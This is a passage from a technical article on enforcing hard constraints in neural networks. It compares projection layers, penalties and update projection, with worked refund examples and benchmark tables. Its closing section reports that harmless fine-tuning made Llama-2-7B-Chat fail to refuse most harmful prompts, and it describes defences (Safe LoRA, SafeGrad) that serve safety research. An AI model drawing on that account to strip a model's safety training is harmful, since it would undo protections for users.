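The layer returns z right after projecting it onto A, which includes all the equations, so equality constraints hold after any number of rounds, up to rounding error. The limits are in B, which z only approaches as K grows. If the airline required the two refunds to add up to exactly $400, they would do so from the first round, but either refund could still slightly exceed its cap. For linear rules, the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor per round, as it does here. For other convex sets, the general guarantee is weaker, with an error proportional to 1/K. A developer who can't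 accept even a five-cent overpayment can set the layer's limit slightly below the real one.

The number of rounds depends heavily on how the constraints are scaled. On a problem with 1,000 variables, the automatic tuning procedure set the number at 350 for the original constraint matrix and 50 after rescaling its rows and columns. During training, Πnet passes gradients through the projection by solving one system of linear equations at the final point, because storing every round would use a lot of memory.

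### Run times and success rates

Grontas and colleagues tested Πnet on optimisation problems in which the network must find the y that minimises an objective under linear constraints. The small problems have 100 variables, 50 equalities and 50 inequalities, and the large ones have ten times as many of each. The inequalities are fixed, while the right-hand sides of the equalities vary between instances. Each dataset has 10,000 instances, of which 1,024 are for testing. A solution counts as a success if it violates no constraint by more than 0.001 and its objective value is at most 5% above the one a conventional solver finds.

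The main alternative to projection is DC3, which Donti, Rolnick and Kolter published in 2021. A neural network predicts some of the variables, and DC3 computes the rest from the equality constraints. It then takes a few gradient steps to reduce any violations of the inequality constraints. DC3 also works with nonlinear constraints, but the gradient steps may stop before the violations are gone.

With a non-convex objective, Πnet succeeded on the vast majority of test problems. DC3's solutions were too far from optimal on the small problems, and on the large ones they also violated the constraints by amounts that Grontas and colleagues consider unacceptable for any practical use. The large-problem results may understate what DC3 can do, because its training diverged with the default settings and the researchers had to cut the size of its correction steps to 10⁻⁸. But Min and Azizan, who ran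 DC3 on a similar problem with 100 variables, also found its solutions suboptimal, though feasible. Its average objective value was −12.57, compared with −14.28 for the solver, a gap of 12%. Their own method came within about 1% of the solver. Both teams were promoting a competing layer, but they agree that DC3's solutions are suboptimal.

Median run times were as follows. For the convex problems, the solver reuses calculations from one problem to the next, which makes it faster.

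| Problem | DC3 | Πnet | Conventional solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-convex cost, 100 variables, one instance | 1.9 ms | 5.6 ms | 33 ms |
| The same, 1,024 instances | 2.0 ms | 13 ms | 42 s |
| Non-convex cost, 1,000 variables, one instance | 1.6 ms | 6.3 ms | 10 s |
| The same, 1,024 instances | 25 ms | 280 ms | 3 hours |
| Convex cost, 100 variables, one instance | 3.3 ms | 5.5 ms | 0.6 ms |
| Convex cost, 1,000 variables, one instance | 7.2 ms | 6.3 ms | 60 ms |

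Most of Πnet's advantage comes from large problems and from batches, which a graphics processor can handle in parallel. On a single small convex problem, the ordinary solver is about nine times faster and needs no training, so a company that solves a few such problems a minute has little reason to train a network.

### Linear rules without iteration

HardNet avoids the rounds. It handles linear rules with a lower and an upper limit, b_low ≤ Ay ≤ b_high, where A is now the matrix of the rules' coefficients and everything except y may depend on the input. The layer measures how far each rule's value is outside its limits, then multiplies these amounts by the pseudoinverse of A, which converts the required changes in the rules' values into changes in the outputs. This moves the value of every violated rule exactly to its limit and leaves the values of satisfied rules unchanged.

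The second property means that HardNet generally doesn't find the nearest point. Suppose the airline adds a rule that the first passenger can get at most $350. The raw output (3, 2) satisfies this rule, and the nearest feasible point is still (2.5, 1.5). But HardNet holds the first refund at $300 because a rule now applies to it, so the whole $100 comes off the second refund and the result is (3, 1). If the correct refunds are $200 each, the raw output is 1 away from the right answer and the corrected output is 1.41 away. True projection onto a convex set never moves the output further from the right answer, as long as the right answer is in the set.

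HardNet also requires the rules to be independent of each other, so there can't be more rules than outputs. If two refunds each have their own cap and also share a cap, there are three rules for two outputs, which Πnet can handle but HardNet can't. Min and Azizan prove that, within these limits, if a type of network can approximate a class of functions, it can still approximate the ones that obey the rules once the layer is added.

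One HardNet experiment tested enforcement on unfamiliar inputs. Networks were trained on 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2, then tested between −2 and 2, with forbidden regions that changed along the range. The largest violation was 3.16 for a plain network, 3.70 for one trained with a penalty, 2.31 for DC3 and zero for HardNet. The penalty applied only to the training inputs, and over the wider test range it made the largest violation worse. HardNet also had the lowest squared error, at 0.16 compared with 1.85 for the plain network, because the constraints kept its predictions roughly right where it had no training data.

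In a second experiment, a controller steered a simple vehicle around two obstacles. The penalty-trained network and DC3 both had a cost of about 480 but crossed the safety margin. HardNet never crossed it and had a cost of 519. A standard safe controller, which stays as close as possible to a plan that ignores the obstacles, had a cost of 948.

Constante, Chen and Li (2025), in *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules*, also avoid iteration. They take a weighted average of the outputs of two networks, one trained for accuracy and one whose output satisfies the rules for every possible input. Suppose the accurate network returns (3, 2) and the safe one returns (1, 1). Their totals are 5 and 2, so a weight of one third on the safe output is just enough to bring the total down to the limit of 4, at (2.33, 1.67). The allowed set is convex and contains the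 safe output, so increasing the weight on that output eventually brings the average into the set and then keeps it there.

The hard part is building the safe network. Constante and colleagues use linear decision rules, a technique from robust optimisation that makes the safe output a linear function of the input. A refund of half the fare is a simple example, since it is within the cap for every ticket. They acknowledge that linear rules may be too crude for a highly nonlinear task, and they leave non-convex sets and more efficient handling of equalities to future work.

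### Nonlinear rules

Many physical rules are nonlinear. For example, the tip of a robot arm with a fixed length of 5 must lie on the circle y₁² + y₂² = 25. *ENFORCE* (Lastrucci and Schweidtmann, 2025) handles such equations by replacing the curve with its tangent near the current point, projecting onto the tangent, and repeating until the error is small enough. From a raw output of (4, 4), where the left side is 7 too large, the first step gives (3.5625, 3.5625) and an error of 0.38. The second step reduces the error to 0.0014.

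In a test of ENFORCE, a network had to fit two oscillating curves linked by a nonlinear equation. The worst violation, as a percentage of the largest value of any variable, was 17% for a plain network, 7.8% for one with a penalty, and below 0.0001% with ENFORCE. The average violation was about 1.5% for the plain network, with or without the penalty. ENFORCE added 6 ms to a batch of 1,000 predictions. The computing time for each ENFORCE step grows with the cube of the number of constraints, so the method becomes slow above roughly 1,000 constraints. It also doesn't handle inequalities.

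*HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to inequalities. Repeating the original HardNet step on a nonlinear constraint can get stuck, because the step holds every satisfied constraint at its current value, and reaching the allowed set may require some of those values to change. HardNet++ adds a damping term that lets those values shift a little. The paper proves that violations then shrink exponentially towards zero, provided that the constraints are smooth enough, the damping is strong enough, and the slope of the total violation is never zero while any violation remains. The last condition matters most, because without it the steps can stall at a forbidden point where no small change reduces the violation.

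HardNet++ was tested on steering a vehicle past an obstacle, a problem with 50 variables and 80 constraints, using 500 rounds per output. The average objective value was 1.4% above the optimum, compared with 13.6% for DC3 and 24.8% for a penalty. The worst violation of the obstacle rule was 0.006, about a tenth of DC3's. However, HardNet++ had a worst error of 0.058 in the equations of motion, which DC3 satisfies exactly because it solves them for some of the variables. A proof about the limit of infinitely many rounds doesn't establish how much violation remains after 500.

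The follow-up paper *Scaling Up Nonlinear Constraint Enforcement in Neural Networks via Adaptive Screening* (Goertzen, Bae and Azizan, 2026) makes the method practical for larger problems by skipping, in each round, the inequalities that the current output satisfies by a wide margin. The test problem was to find the cheapest way to run a model power grid with 118 connection points and 835 constraints, 372 of which limit the flow through transmission lines. On average, only 21.5 of those 372 remained after screening in each round. With screening, 100 rounds gave about the same cost and violations as 500 rounds without it, and the time per instance fell from 34.4 ms to 6.1 ms. A conventional solver took 11.4 seconds on a standard processor. Some violation remained, and the largest for any inequality was 0.026 in the comparable 500-round run.

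Stopping too early made costs look misleadingly low. After 100 rounds without screening, the network's solutions had costs 2.9% lower than the solver's on average, and lower in all 200 test cases, but only because they violated constraints. Comparing such systems on cost alone would favor the one that violates constraints the most, so cost figures are meaningful only alongside violation figures. Screening also matters for audits, since the output for a given input can depend slightly on the others in its batch. This happens because all inputs in a batch share one list of active constraints.

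### Measured violations with a penalty and with projection

Iftakher, Golder and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints*, compare soft and hard enforcement on otherwise identical networks. Their method, KKT-Hardnet, writes down the equations that the nearest feasible point must satisfy and solves them with Newton's method, which repeatedly replaces the equations with linear approximations. The first of their examples has a rule with a cubed output. In the second, the rule is linear in the outputs, so a formula gives the projection directly. The penalty had a fixed weight of 100. These are the results on held-out data:

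| | No enforcement | Penalty | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic rule, average violation | 9.13 | 0.124 | 0.000000035 |
| Cubic rule, squared error | 123.5 | 606.6 | 75.9 |
| Linear rule, average violation | 2.51 | 2.55 | 0.00000042 |
| Linear rule, squared error | 12.5 | 100.4 | 7.9 |

On the cubic rule, the penalty reduced violations by a factor of about 70 but made the predictions nearly five times worse, while projection improved both. The linear result is weaker evidence against penalties. A weight of 100 raised the error eightfold without reducing the violation at all, which suggests the baseline was badly tuned, and the researchers report no other weight. The tiny violations in the last column don't depend on that tuning because they result from the projection itself.

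The methods compare as follows.

| Method | Rules it can handle | How well they hold |
|---|---|---|
| HardNet | Linear, independent, no more than the number of outputs | Exactly, up to rounding |
| Decision rules | Linear, with a safe output for every input | Exactly, up to rounding |
| Πnet | Convex | Equalities up to rounding, inequalities within a tolerance |
| DC3 | Linear and nonlinear | Equalities by computation, inequalities not guaranteed |
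| ENFORCE | Nonlinear equalities | Within a chosen tolerance, if the steps converge |
| HardNet++ | Nonlinear equalities and inequalities | Approaching zero violation under the stated conditions |
| KKT-Hardnet | Nonlinear equalities and inequalities | Within a chosen tolerance, if the steps converge |

The strongest guarantees apply to linear rules. For nonlinear rules, a developer can still get hard enforcement by checking the finished output and withholding it if the violation is too large, but then needs a fallback for withheld outputs.

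### When the nearest allowed output is a bad one

Projection requires an explicit constraint set, and mistakes in the set carry over to the output. If the booking record shows the wrong fare, the layer clips the refund to that fare. In one example from Iftakher and colleagues, the training data follow y = x² for x between 1 and 2, but the rule says y must not exceed x, so every training point breaks it. At x = 1.8, the layer would lower an accurate prediction of 3.24 to 1.8, the highest output the rule allows.

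The allowed set must also contain at least one point. Suppose a new regulation guarantees a refund of at least $350 for a certain delay, but the airline still caps refunds at the $300 fare. No refund satisfies both rules. A simple clipping program would return $300 or $350, depending on which limit it applies last, without reporting the conflict. Software that builds constraints from changing records therefore needs a separate check that they can all be met at the same time.

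Requiring convexity is a bigger restriction in practice. Grontas and colleagues used Πnet to plan routes for fleets of up to 15 vehicles, with limits on speed, acceleration and position. They left out collision avoidance because the set of routes on which two vehicles keep their distance isn't convex. A vehicle can pass another on the left or on the right, but the average of those two routes goes through the other vehicle.

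Even an exact projection can make an output worse if the allowed set is non-convex. Suppose the airline allows only a full refund or none, so the allowed values for the $300 ticket are $0 and $300. If the right answer is $0 and the network returns $160, projection moves the output to $300, the nearest allowed value, and increases the error from $160 to $300. Lastrucci and Schweidtmann describe the same problem for curved surfaces, and in training they switch on their projection only when it reduces the loss. For non-convex rules, solving KKT-Hardnet's equations may also give a feasible point that isn't the nearest one.

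Even with a correct, convex set, projection guarantees only that the output is allowed. A faulty refund model that returned $5,000 for every request would, after clipping, give every customer a full refund. Its compliance rate would be 100%, but the airline would lose money on every claim it should have refused. The fault would be obvious from the raw outputs, so it is worth recording how far the layer moves each one. Grontas and colleagues found that adding the layer only after training gave solutions with worse objective values than training with it, though constraint violations were the same.

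## Whether to train with the projection in place

A developer can train a network without the projection and attach it afterwards, or keep the projection in place during training. In the second case, the loss depends on the corrected output, so the network learns to account for the correction. Grontas and colleagues, who built Πnet, give three arguments for training with the projection in place.

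### What training without the rule can miss

Their first argument is that some problems have no finite answer without constraints. In their example, an unconstrained network's outputs grow towards plus infinity for positive inputs and minus infinity for negative ones. An airline model that proposes refunds for two passengers has the same problem if training rewards only customer satisfaction. If satisfaction is 2y₁ + y₂, where y₁ and y₂ are the two refunds in hundreds of dollars, larger refunds always score higher, so training never converges.

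Projecting such a model's outputs after training may or may not give the best allowed result. If neither refund can be negative and the total can't exceed 4, the best allowed pair is (4, 0), with a satisfaction of 8. A raw output of (200, 100) projects to that pair, but a raw output of (100, 100) projects to (2, 2), with a satisfaction of 6. The developer could get either one, depending on how the training algorithm happened to scale its steps.

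The second argument is that projecting the unconstrained answer can miss the constrained one, even when the unconstrained problem has an answer. In the Πnet example, the best unconstrained output for an input x is x + 2, the rule is y ≤ x, and the best allowed output is x − 2. For x = 3, a network trained without the projection learns to return 5, and the projection lowers this to 3, but the best allowed output is 1. When the output is a single number, this error requires an objective with two local minima, one on each side of the limit. If the only minimum were above the limit, the best allowed output would be the limit itself.

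When there are several outputs, projection can miss the best allowed answer even if the loss has only one minimum. Suppose the ideal refunds are (3, 2), their total can't exceed 4, and errors in the first refund matter more, so the loss is 4(y₁ − 3)² + (y₂ − 2)². Projection takes 0.5 off each refund and returns (2.5, 1.5), with a loss of 1.25. The best allowed pair is (2.8, 1.2), with a loss of 0.8.

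If errors in both refunds count equally, the projected pair is also the best pair. In general, when the loss is plain squared error and the allowed set is convex, projecting the ideal unconstrained prediction gives the ideal constrained prediction. The second argument is therefore strongest when a network minimises some other objective, as in the optimisation problems that Πnet was built for.

The third argument comes from an experiment by Grontas and colleagues, who trained one network with penalties and added the projection only at inference, and trained another through the projection. After about 8 seconds of training each on their non-convex benchmark with 100 variables, the first network's average objective value was 2.178% above the conventional solver's, and the second's was 0.216% above it. With 50 seconds of training, the second network reached 0.07%, while neither more training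 nor more tuning improved the first.

Constraint violations were the same for both networks because both used the same projection at inference. Feasibility therefore depended on the inference step, while training explained the difference in quality. Another test, which varied the number of projection rounds at test time, supports this. More rounds reduced the violations but left the objective value unchanged, except when there were very few rounds, such as two.

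A tenfold improvement is large, but 2.2% is still within the Πnet benchmark's 5% margin for success, so the simpler procedure would be good enough for some uses.

### How a gradient passes through a projection

Training through a projection requires calculating how a small change in the raw output changes the projected one. With a limit of 4 on the total, refunds of (3, 2) project to (2.5, 1.5). Raising the first raw refund by 0.1 changes the result to (2.55, 1.45). The slopes with respect to the first raw refund are therefore 0.5 for the first projected refund and −0.5 for the second.

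If the projection has a formula, the software can differentiate it directly. Πnet, which runs a loop instead, gets the slopes from the loop's end point by using the implicit function theorem. Write one round as s → Φ(s, y_raw), where s is the running point. Once the loop has converged, another round changes nothing, so s = Φ(s, y_raw). If the raw output now changes by a small amount dy, s must change by an amount ds that keeps the equation true:

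ds = A·ds + B·dy, so ds = (I − A)⁻¹B·dy

Here A and B are the slopes of a single round with respect to s and y_raw, and I is the identity matrix. In a one-dimensional problem where both slopes are 1/3, s changes half as much as y_raw, however many rounds the loop took to converge.

Inverting a large matrix takes a lot of computation, so Grontas and colleagues solve the equation approximately. By default, they use at most 25 steps, each requiring about as much computation as one round of the projection. They compared the resulting gradients with slopes measured by slightly changing the raw output, and the two agreed closely after relatively few steps.

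### Raw outputs that end up at the same point

A correct gradient can still be useless for training. Suppose the model outputs a $340 refund for the $300 ticket, and the right refund is $240. Clipping returns $300, which is $60 too much. Clipping would also return $300 for a raw output of $339, so the gradient is zero and the network learns nothing from this example. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* calls this gradient saturation, and it happens because an ordinary projection sends many forbidden outputs to the same boundary point.

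When a rule links several outputs, only part of the gradient disappears. Suppose the raw refunds are (3, 2), the projected refunds are (2.5, 1.5), and the correct refunds are (1, 1). The squared error has a gradient of (3, 1) at the projected point, which would normally lower both refunds. After passing through the projection, the gradient becomes (1, −1), so training lowers the first raw refund and raises the second by the same amount, leaving the raw total at 5. The projected refunds move towards (2, 2) and stop there, at twice the correct values.

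The missing part of the gradient doesn't matter if the right answer lies on the same limit, because the output then only has to move along that limit. The best solutions to optimisation problems often lie on a limit, which may be why Πnet trains well despite this kind of projection. In a real network, training on other examples also changes the shared weights, which can move a stuck output back into the allowed set.

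Soft-radial projection removes the overlap by giving every raw output its own point inside the allowed set. It starts from an anchor u₀, a fixed point well inside the set, and draws a ray from there through the raw output u. If u is forbidden, q(u) is the point where the ray leaves the set. Otherwise q(u) is u itself. The layer then returns

p(u) = u₀ + r × (q(u) − u₀),

where r is a fraction that rises towards 1 as u gets further from the anchor. One of the proposed forms is r = 0.05 + 0.95ρ/(ρ + 1), where ρ is the squared distance from the anchor. With an anchor of $150 and amounts in hundreds of dollars, it compares with clipping as follows.

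| Raw refund | Clipped | Slope | Soft-radial | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $180 | $180 | 1 | $154 | 0.27 |
| $340 | $300 | 0 | $269 | 0.25 |
| $500 | $300 | 0 | $289 | 0.06 |
| $1,000 | $300 | 0 | $298 | 0.005 |

The slope is never zero, but it becomes very small for raw outputs far outside the set. The layer also never returns exactly $300, so a customer owed a full refund would get slightly less.

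One task in the soft-radial experiments was to divide a portfolio among 11 assets with at most 25% in each. The Sharpe ratio (average return divided by volatility) was 0.70 with the soft-radial layer and 0.44 with ordinary projection. In a second task, assigning vehicles to 150 city zones, the soft-radial layer served 84% of demand and projection served 72%. Saturation can't fully explain these gaps, because RAYEN, an earlier method that clips outputs along the same kind of ray, also sends many raw outputs to the same point. RAYEN still reached a Sharpe ratio of 0.60 and served 84% of demand.

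RAYEN did better than the soft-radial layer in a test where every optimum lay on the boundary. Their average shortfalls were 5.3% and 6.4%, respectively, of the possible improvement over the anchor. A developer who expects the best answers to lie on the boundary therefore has some reason to prefer clipping.

Soft-radial projection is a poor choice for a network that has already been trained, because it changes allowed outputs too. In the table, it turns a correct refund of $180 into $154. In the same paper's tests on a set of optimisation problems, the objective gap was 2.6% when training included the layer throughout and 23.7% when the layer was attached to a pretrained network. For RAYEN, which leaves allowed outputs alone, the gaps were 3.1% and 17.6%. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the harm of attaching a layer late, since the pretrained networks had 20 passes through the training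 data and the others had 50.

Training the pretrained networks for another 30 passes with the layer in place reduced their gaps to 2.9% for soft-radial projection and 3.6% for RAYEN. A developer who has a suitable network and can change its weights can therefore get most of the benefit without training a new one from scratch.

### One projection step during training

Nonlinear rules make training through a projection expensive. Each projection step needs the slope of every constraint, and a typical method takes several steps for each training step and stores them all. Aebersold, Massoudi and Fuge (2026), in *Only Project Once*, take a single projection step and pass no gradient through it. Their method, the Projection-Adaptive Loss (PAL), repeats the following:

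1. The network produces a raw output, and the software computes its cost and its violation of each constraint.
2. One projection step moves the output towards the allowed set. The software records the distance moved and the violations that remain.
3. A training step lowers the cost of the raw output, plus a weighted sum of its violations and the distance moved.
4. The weight on each constraint rises if the violation remaining after projection is above a threshold, and falls if it is below. The weight on distance follows the same rule.

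The weights change with the logarithm of the remaining violation. With a threshold of 0.0001 and a growth rate of 0.01, a remaining violation of 0.0005 adds 0.01 × log₁₀ 5, or about 0.007, to the weight, and a remaining violation of 0.00001 subtracts 0.01.

This weight resembles a Lagrange multiplier, but it depends on the violation left after a projection step. One step repairs a single linear rule, so the weight for that rule stays at zero. A strongly curved rule leaves a large violation, so training pushes the network to satisfy more of that rule by itself. At inference, PAL takes up to ten projection steps. On one test problem, the largest violation was 0.0008 after one step, 0.0000002 after two, and within rounding error after five.

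Aebersold and colleagues compared PAL with DC3, the method that solves for some variables and corrects the rest, on a model power grid with 576 constraints. PAL trained in 3 hours 50 minutes and DC3 in 9 hours 52 minutes. PAL's largest violation was also smaller, at 0.0015 compared with 0.0053, and its running cost was about 1% lower. In two other tests, the constraints depended on large neural networks, one of them a video model that predicts wind between buildings. Methods that project repeatedly during training ran out of memory on both tests, while PAL needed 4.4 GB and 25.7 GB for a single example.

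Over six synthetic problems, a network trained with adaptive penalties and given the projection only at inference satisfied the constraints almost every time, as PAL did. Its average objective value was 3.32 above the optimum, compared with 0.01 for PAL. Most of that gap comes from one problem, and without it the averages are about 0.10 and 0.01. On two of the six problems, adding the projection only at inference did just as well as PAL. Five of the six were designed so that projection alone could not find the best answer.

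The power grid results are a stronger reason to prepare the network for the projection during training. Adding the projection only after training reduced the largest violation from 11 to 0.38, but none of the outputs met the constraints. A projection onto a convex set, such as Πnet's, converges from any starting point, but when the constraints are nonlinear, the steps can fail if the raw output starts too far from the feasible set. Training then affects feasibility as well as quality.

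PAL's advantage in feasibility can come with a worse objective value. On a problem with a very strongly curved constraint, PAL met the constraint in essentially all test cases and the late projection in 78%, but PAL's average objective gap was 2.69, compared with 0.56 for the late projection. All of these tests are optimisation problems. Aebersold and colleagues leave tasks that fit a network to data for future work.

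### Starting with penalties

PAL's loss uses the cost of the raw output, although the user receives the projected one. On a small problem with two variables, Aebersold and colleagues tried using the projected output's cost instead, with gradients passing through the projection. This made the gradient about 10,000 times smaller, and the network hardly changed during training. The projection had removed the part of the gradient perpendicular to the allowed set, which was the part most important for an untrained network. When they switched to the projected cost halfway through training, the network's results stayed good because its raw outputs were already close to the set.

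Other methods use a warm-up before enforcing the constraints fully. ENFORCE, which projects repeatedly onto the tangent of a curved constraint, can train with penalties first and turn on its projection later. SnareNet, a similar method, starts with loosened constraints and tightens them gradually. Aebersold and colleagues suspect that these warm-ups are why earlier papers didn't report vanishing gradients. A warm-up with penalties also saves computation by avoiding projection early in training, when the raw outputs are poor anyway.

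Delaying the projection until it helps doesn't always work. On the power grid problem, ENFORCE diverged in its first pass through the data when it always projected. With its optional check, which skips any projection step that doesn't lower the loss, it skipped them all and so trained without the projection.

### Mixing outputs that are already allowed

A network can also avoid projecting its outputs altogether. In *Learning to Price Electricity for Optimal Demand Response*, Shang, Mehrabi and colleagues (2026) needed a network that sets 24 hourly electricity prices from information such as weather forecasts and keeps every price schedule inside a fixed convex set. They argue that repeatedly projecting predicted prices can make training unstable, with no guarantee of convergence, and that penalties can still leave prices outside the set. They also consider solving an optimisation problem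 inside the training loop too slow.

Their network stores several allowed price schedules, called prototypes, and outputs only the weights for averaging them. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so the average stays in the allowed set. For the two refunds, the prototypes could be (4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 0). Weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give (2, 1), with a total of 3. Training also adjusts the prototypes, and projection is needed only to keep them in the set.

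Shang and colleagues prove that enough prototypes and neurons can approximate any continuous rule for setting allowed prices, but this doesn't guarantee that training will find the best rule. Their convergence result is for a simpler problem that ignores the weather and other inputs. The prototypes also have to be allowed for every input, so an airline would need to rescale them for each fare.

### When to add the projection afterwards

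Training with the projection in place is sometimes impossible. For example, a company that gets its refund estimates from another firm's model through an interface can't send gradients back into that model, but it can still clip the numbers it receives. The projection should then leave allowed outputs unchanged, which rules out the soft-radial layer. With text, developers similarly choose whether to train a language model for a format that the decoding software enforces anyway.

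Adding the projection after training also makes sense if the raw outputs seldom break the rule. If 1% of proposed refunds exceed the fare, usually by a few dollars, training through the cap can't improve the other 99% by much. If the original loss was squared error, clipping a good prediction already gives the best allowed value.

Frequent rule changes are another reason to train without the projection, because a network can overfit to the rule it was trained with. Suppose a network trained with the refund cap in place returns a raw output of $600 for every customer who is owed the full $300. Clipping lowers the output to $300, and training doesn't correct the excess because the clipped output has zero slope above the cap. If the airline later raises the cap to $330 to allow goodwill payments, all of these customers get $330. A network trained on past refunds without the cap would have learned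 to return about $300, and would still do so under the new cap.

The same excess makes the raw outputs less useful for monitoring. A large correction normally suggests that something is wrong with the model, but here it would be routine. PAL's penalties on the raw output reduce this problem. When Aebersold and colleagues removed the penalties, the average raw violation rose from 0.06 to 1.19, although about 99% of the projected outputs still met the constraints.

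Developers can sometimes still train with the projection in place when the rules change often. If only the numbers in a rule change, the developer can feed the current limit to the network as an input and train it on a range of limits. Πnet supports this because its constraint set can depend on the input. The developer can add a new kind of rule, such as a minimum refund for long delays, to the projection on the day the rule takes effect, and fine-tune the network later if the corrected outputs are poor.

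## Projecting weight updates during training and fine-tuning

Developers can also apply projection to a model's weights, or to the changes that training makes to them. The basic method, projected gradient descent, repeats two steps:

1. Take an ordinary gradient step.
2. If the new weights lie outside an allowed set, move them to the nearest point inside it.

The simplest refund model computes a refund as θ times the fare. Suppose the developer restricts θ to between 0 and 1, θ is currently 0.98, and the next training record is a $360 refund on a $300 ticket. With a learning rate of 0.01, the gradient step raises θ to about 1.02, and the projection returns it to 1.

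In this model, keeping θ at or below 1 also keeps every refund within the fare. This no longer holds when the model is slightly more complicated. Suppose the refund, in hundreds of dollars, is θ₁ times the fare plus θ₂ times the hours of delay, and both weights must stay between 0 and 1. The weights θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0.2 are allowed, but a two-hour delay on the $300 ticket then gives a refund of $340. For a network with billions of weights, nobody knows how to describe the set of weights that would keep every output within the cap. Update projection can therefore guarantee something about the weights or a training step, but it can't guarantee that each output meets the constraint, as a projection layer can.

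### Removing part of a gradient

Developers often project the gradient instead of the weights. Suppose a model has two weights, the task gradient is (3, 4), and changes along the direction (0, 1) affect safety. Removing the gradient's component along (0, 1) leaves (3, 0), so training changes only the first weight.

This can discard changes that would have helped. Let (0, 1) be the gradient of a safety loss, which is high when the model answers harmful requests. Training subtracts the gradient, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the task gradient (3, 4) changes the weights by (−0.3, −0.4) and lowers the safety loss by about 0.4. A task gradient of (3, −4) would raise the safety loss by the same amount. A one-sided projection removes the component only in the harmful case:

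| Task gradient | Full projection | One-sided projection |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (3, 0) | (3, 4) |
| (3, −4) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |

For a task gradient g and a safety gradient s, the one-sided rule replaces g with g − (g·s/‖s‖²)s whenever g·s is negative. The same formula is used to project an output onto a single linear constraint.

The rule guarantees only that a sufficiently small step along the projected gradient doesn't raise the safety loss on the examples used to compute s. AdamW, a common optimiser for language models, can weaken this guarantee because it rescales the gradient of each weight separately. If the safety gradient is (1, 1), a projected gradient of (2, −2) is harmless, but if AdamW halves the first entry, the step follows (1, −2) and raises the safety loss.

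### Improve the reward, then return to the limit

An early use of update projection in deep learning comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy chooses actions and receives rewards and costs. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) introduced PCPO, a method that aims to maximize reward while keeping the expected total cost below a limit. PCPO first changes the policy to increase the reward, staying within a maximum distance from the old policy. It then moves to the nearest policy whose predicted cost is within the limit.

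Solving either step exactly is impractical for a large network. PCPO therefore treats reward and cost as linear functions of the weights near the current policy, and the distance between policies as quadratic. Suppose the cost limit is 10, the current cost is 9, and the cost gradient is (0, 2). A reward step of (0.5, 1) raises the predicted cost to 11. The projection shortens the step to (0.5, 0.5), which lowers the predicted cost to 10. The actual cost may differ because the cost function is not linear.

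Yang and colleagues prove a bound on the violation after an update that starts from a compliant policy:

cost ≤ h + √(2δ) × γε/(1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor, which gives later costs less weight, and ε measures how much the new policy's actions change the expected cost in the worst state. The bound is loose. With δ = 0.0001, the value used in the paper's experiments, and illustrative values of γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it allows a cost of 24 when the limit is 10. The bound also assumes an exact projection, and it becomes looser if the old policy already violates the limit.

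In practice, PCPO did much better than the bound suggests. The experiments used simulated robots and traffic control, with five runs per task. In one task, a robot earned rewards for moving in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe region. A Lagrangian baseline adapted its penalty weight to past violations, but its constraint costs fluctuated on this task and it increased the reward too conservatively. A fixed weight came close to the limit but took considerable effort to tune. PCPO was the only method that learned compliant policies on every task where it was tested.

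The Lagrangian baseline used plain multiplier updates, without the damping that can reduce such oscillations, and the published curves show it only for the simplest robot. The comparison with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which handles the reward and the limit in a single step, is more extensive. For the same improvement in reward, PCPO had 66 times less constraint violation on the circle task and 15 times less on an object-collection task. CPO's optimisation problem can have no solution when the current policy is already over the limit, but PCPO can still project the policy back. *CSPO* (2026) notes the drawback that PCPO enforces feasibility only after the reward step.

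### Fine-tuning that weakens refusals

Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller dataset. It can undo earlier safety training even if the new data are harmless. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on about 50,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The share of harmful test prompts it failed to refuse rose from 3% to 87%.

They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The result is a change ΔW to each affected weight matrix. Safe LoRA corrects these changes after fine-tuning, without any safety examples:

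1. Subtract the weights of the base model, which has had no safety training, from those of the chat model. The difference V represents what alignment training changed.
2. Project ΔW onto the space that V spans.
3. Measure the cosine similarity between ΔW and its projection. If it is below a threshold, keep the projection. Otherwise keep ΔW.

For an update of (3, 4) and an alignment direction of (0, 1), the projection is (0, 4) and the similarity is 0.8. This is above the threshold of 0.35 that Hsu and colleagues used in one experiment, so the update stays as it is. An update of (3, 0.3) has a similarity of about 0.1, which is below the threshold, so its projection, (0, 0.3), replaces it.

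Gradient projection does the opposite and would turn (3, 4) into (3, 0). Safe LoRA assumes that changes resembling alignment training are safe and that departures from them cause the damage, whereas gradient projection assumes that the safety directions are fragile and that training should not change them.

Hsu and colleagues compared Safe LoRA with mixing ten safety examples into the fine-tuning data. One test used 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples as the data, and its task score is the percentage overlap with reference summaries. The other used the Alpaca instructions alone, and its task score is a general chat score out of 10.

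| Data and method | Harmful prompts not refused | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, plain LoRA | 45.5% | 50.7% |
| Summaries, mixed safety data | 10.3% | 50.2% |
| Summaries, Safe LoRA | 8.8% | 49.8% |
| Alpaca, plain LoRA | 86.7% | 5.06 |
| Alpaca, mixed safety data | 80.0% | 5.64 |
| Alpaca, Safe LoRA | 6.7% | 5.62 |

The two defences are nearly tied on the summaries, though mixing in safety data did slightly better with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The large gap on Alpaca is little evidence about mixing in general, because ten safety examples among 50,000 others are too few to have much effect. The gap does show the convenience of a correction that needs no safety data.

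### Correcting the gradient at every step

*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces SafeGrad, a method for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data. SafeGrad applies the one-sided projection during training. At each step, it computes a task gradient from the customer's data and a safety gradient from a small trusted set of harmful prompts. The safety loss measures how far the model's token probabilities on these prompts have moved from the original model's. SafeGrad removes any part of the task gradient that conflicts with the safety gradient, then adds the safety gradient.

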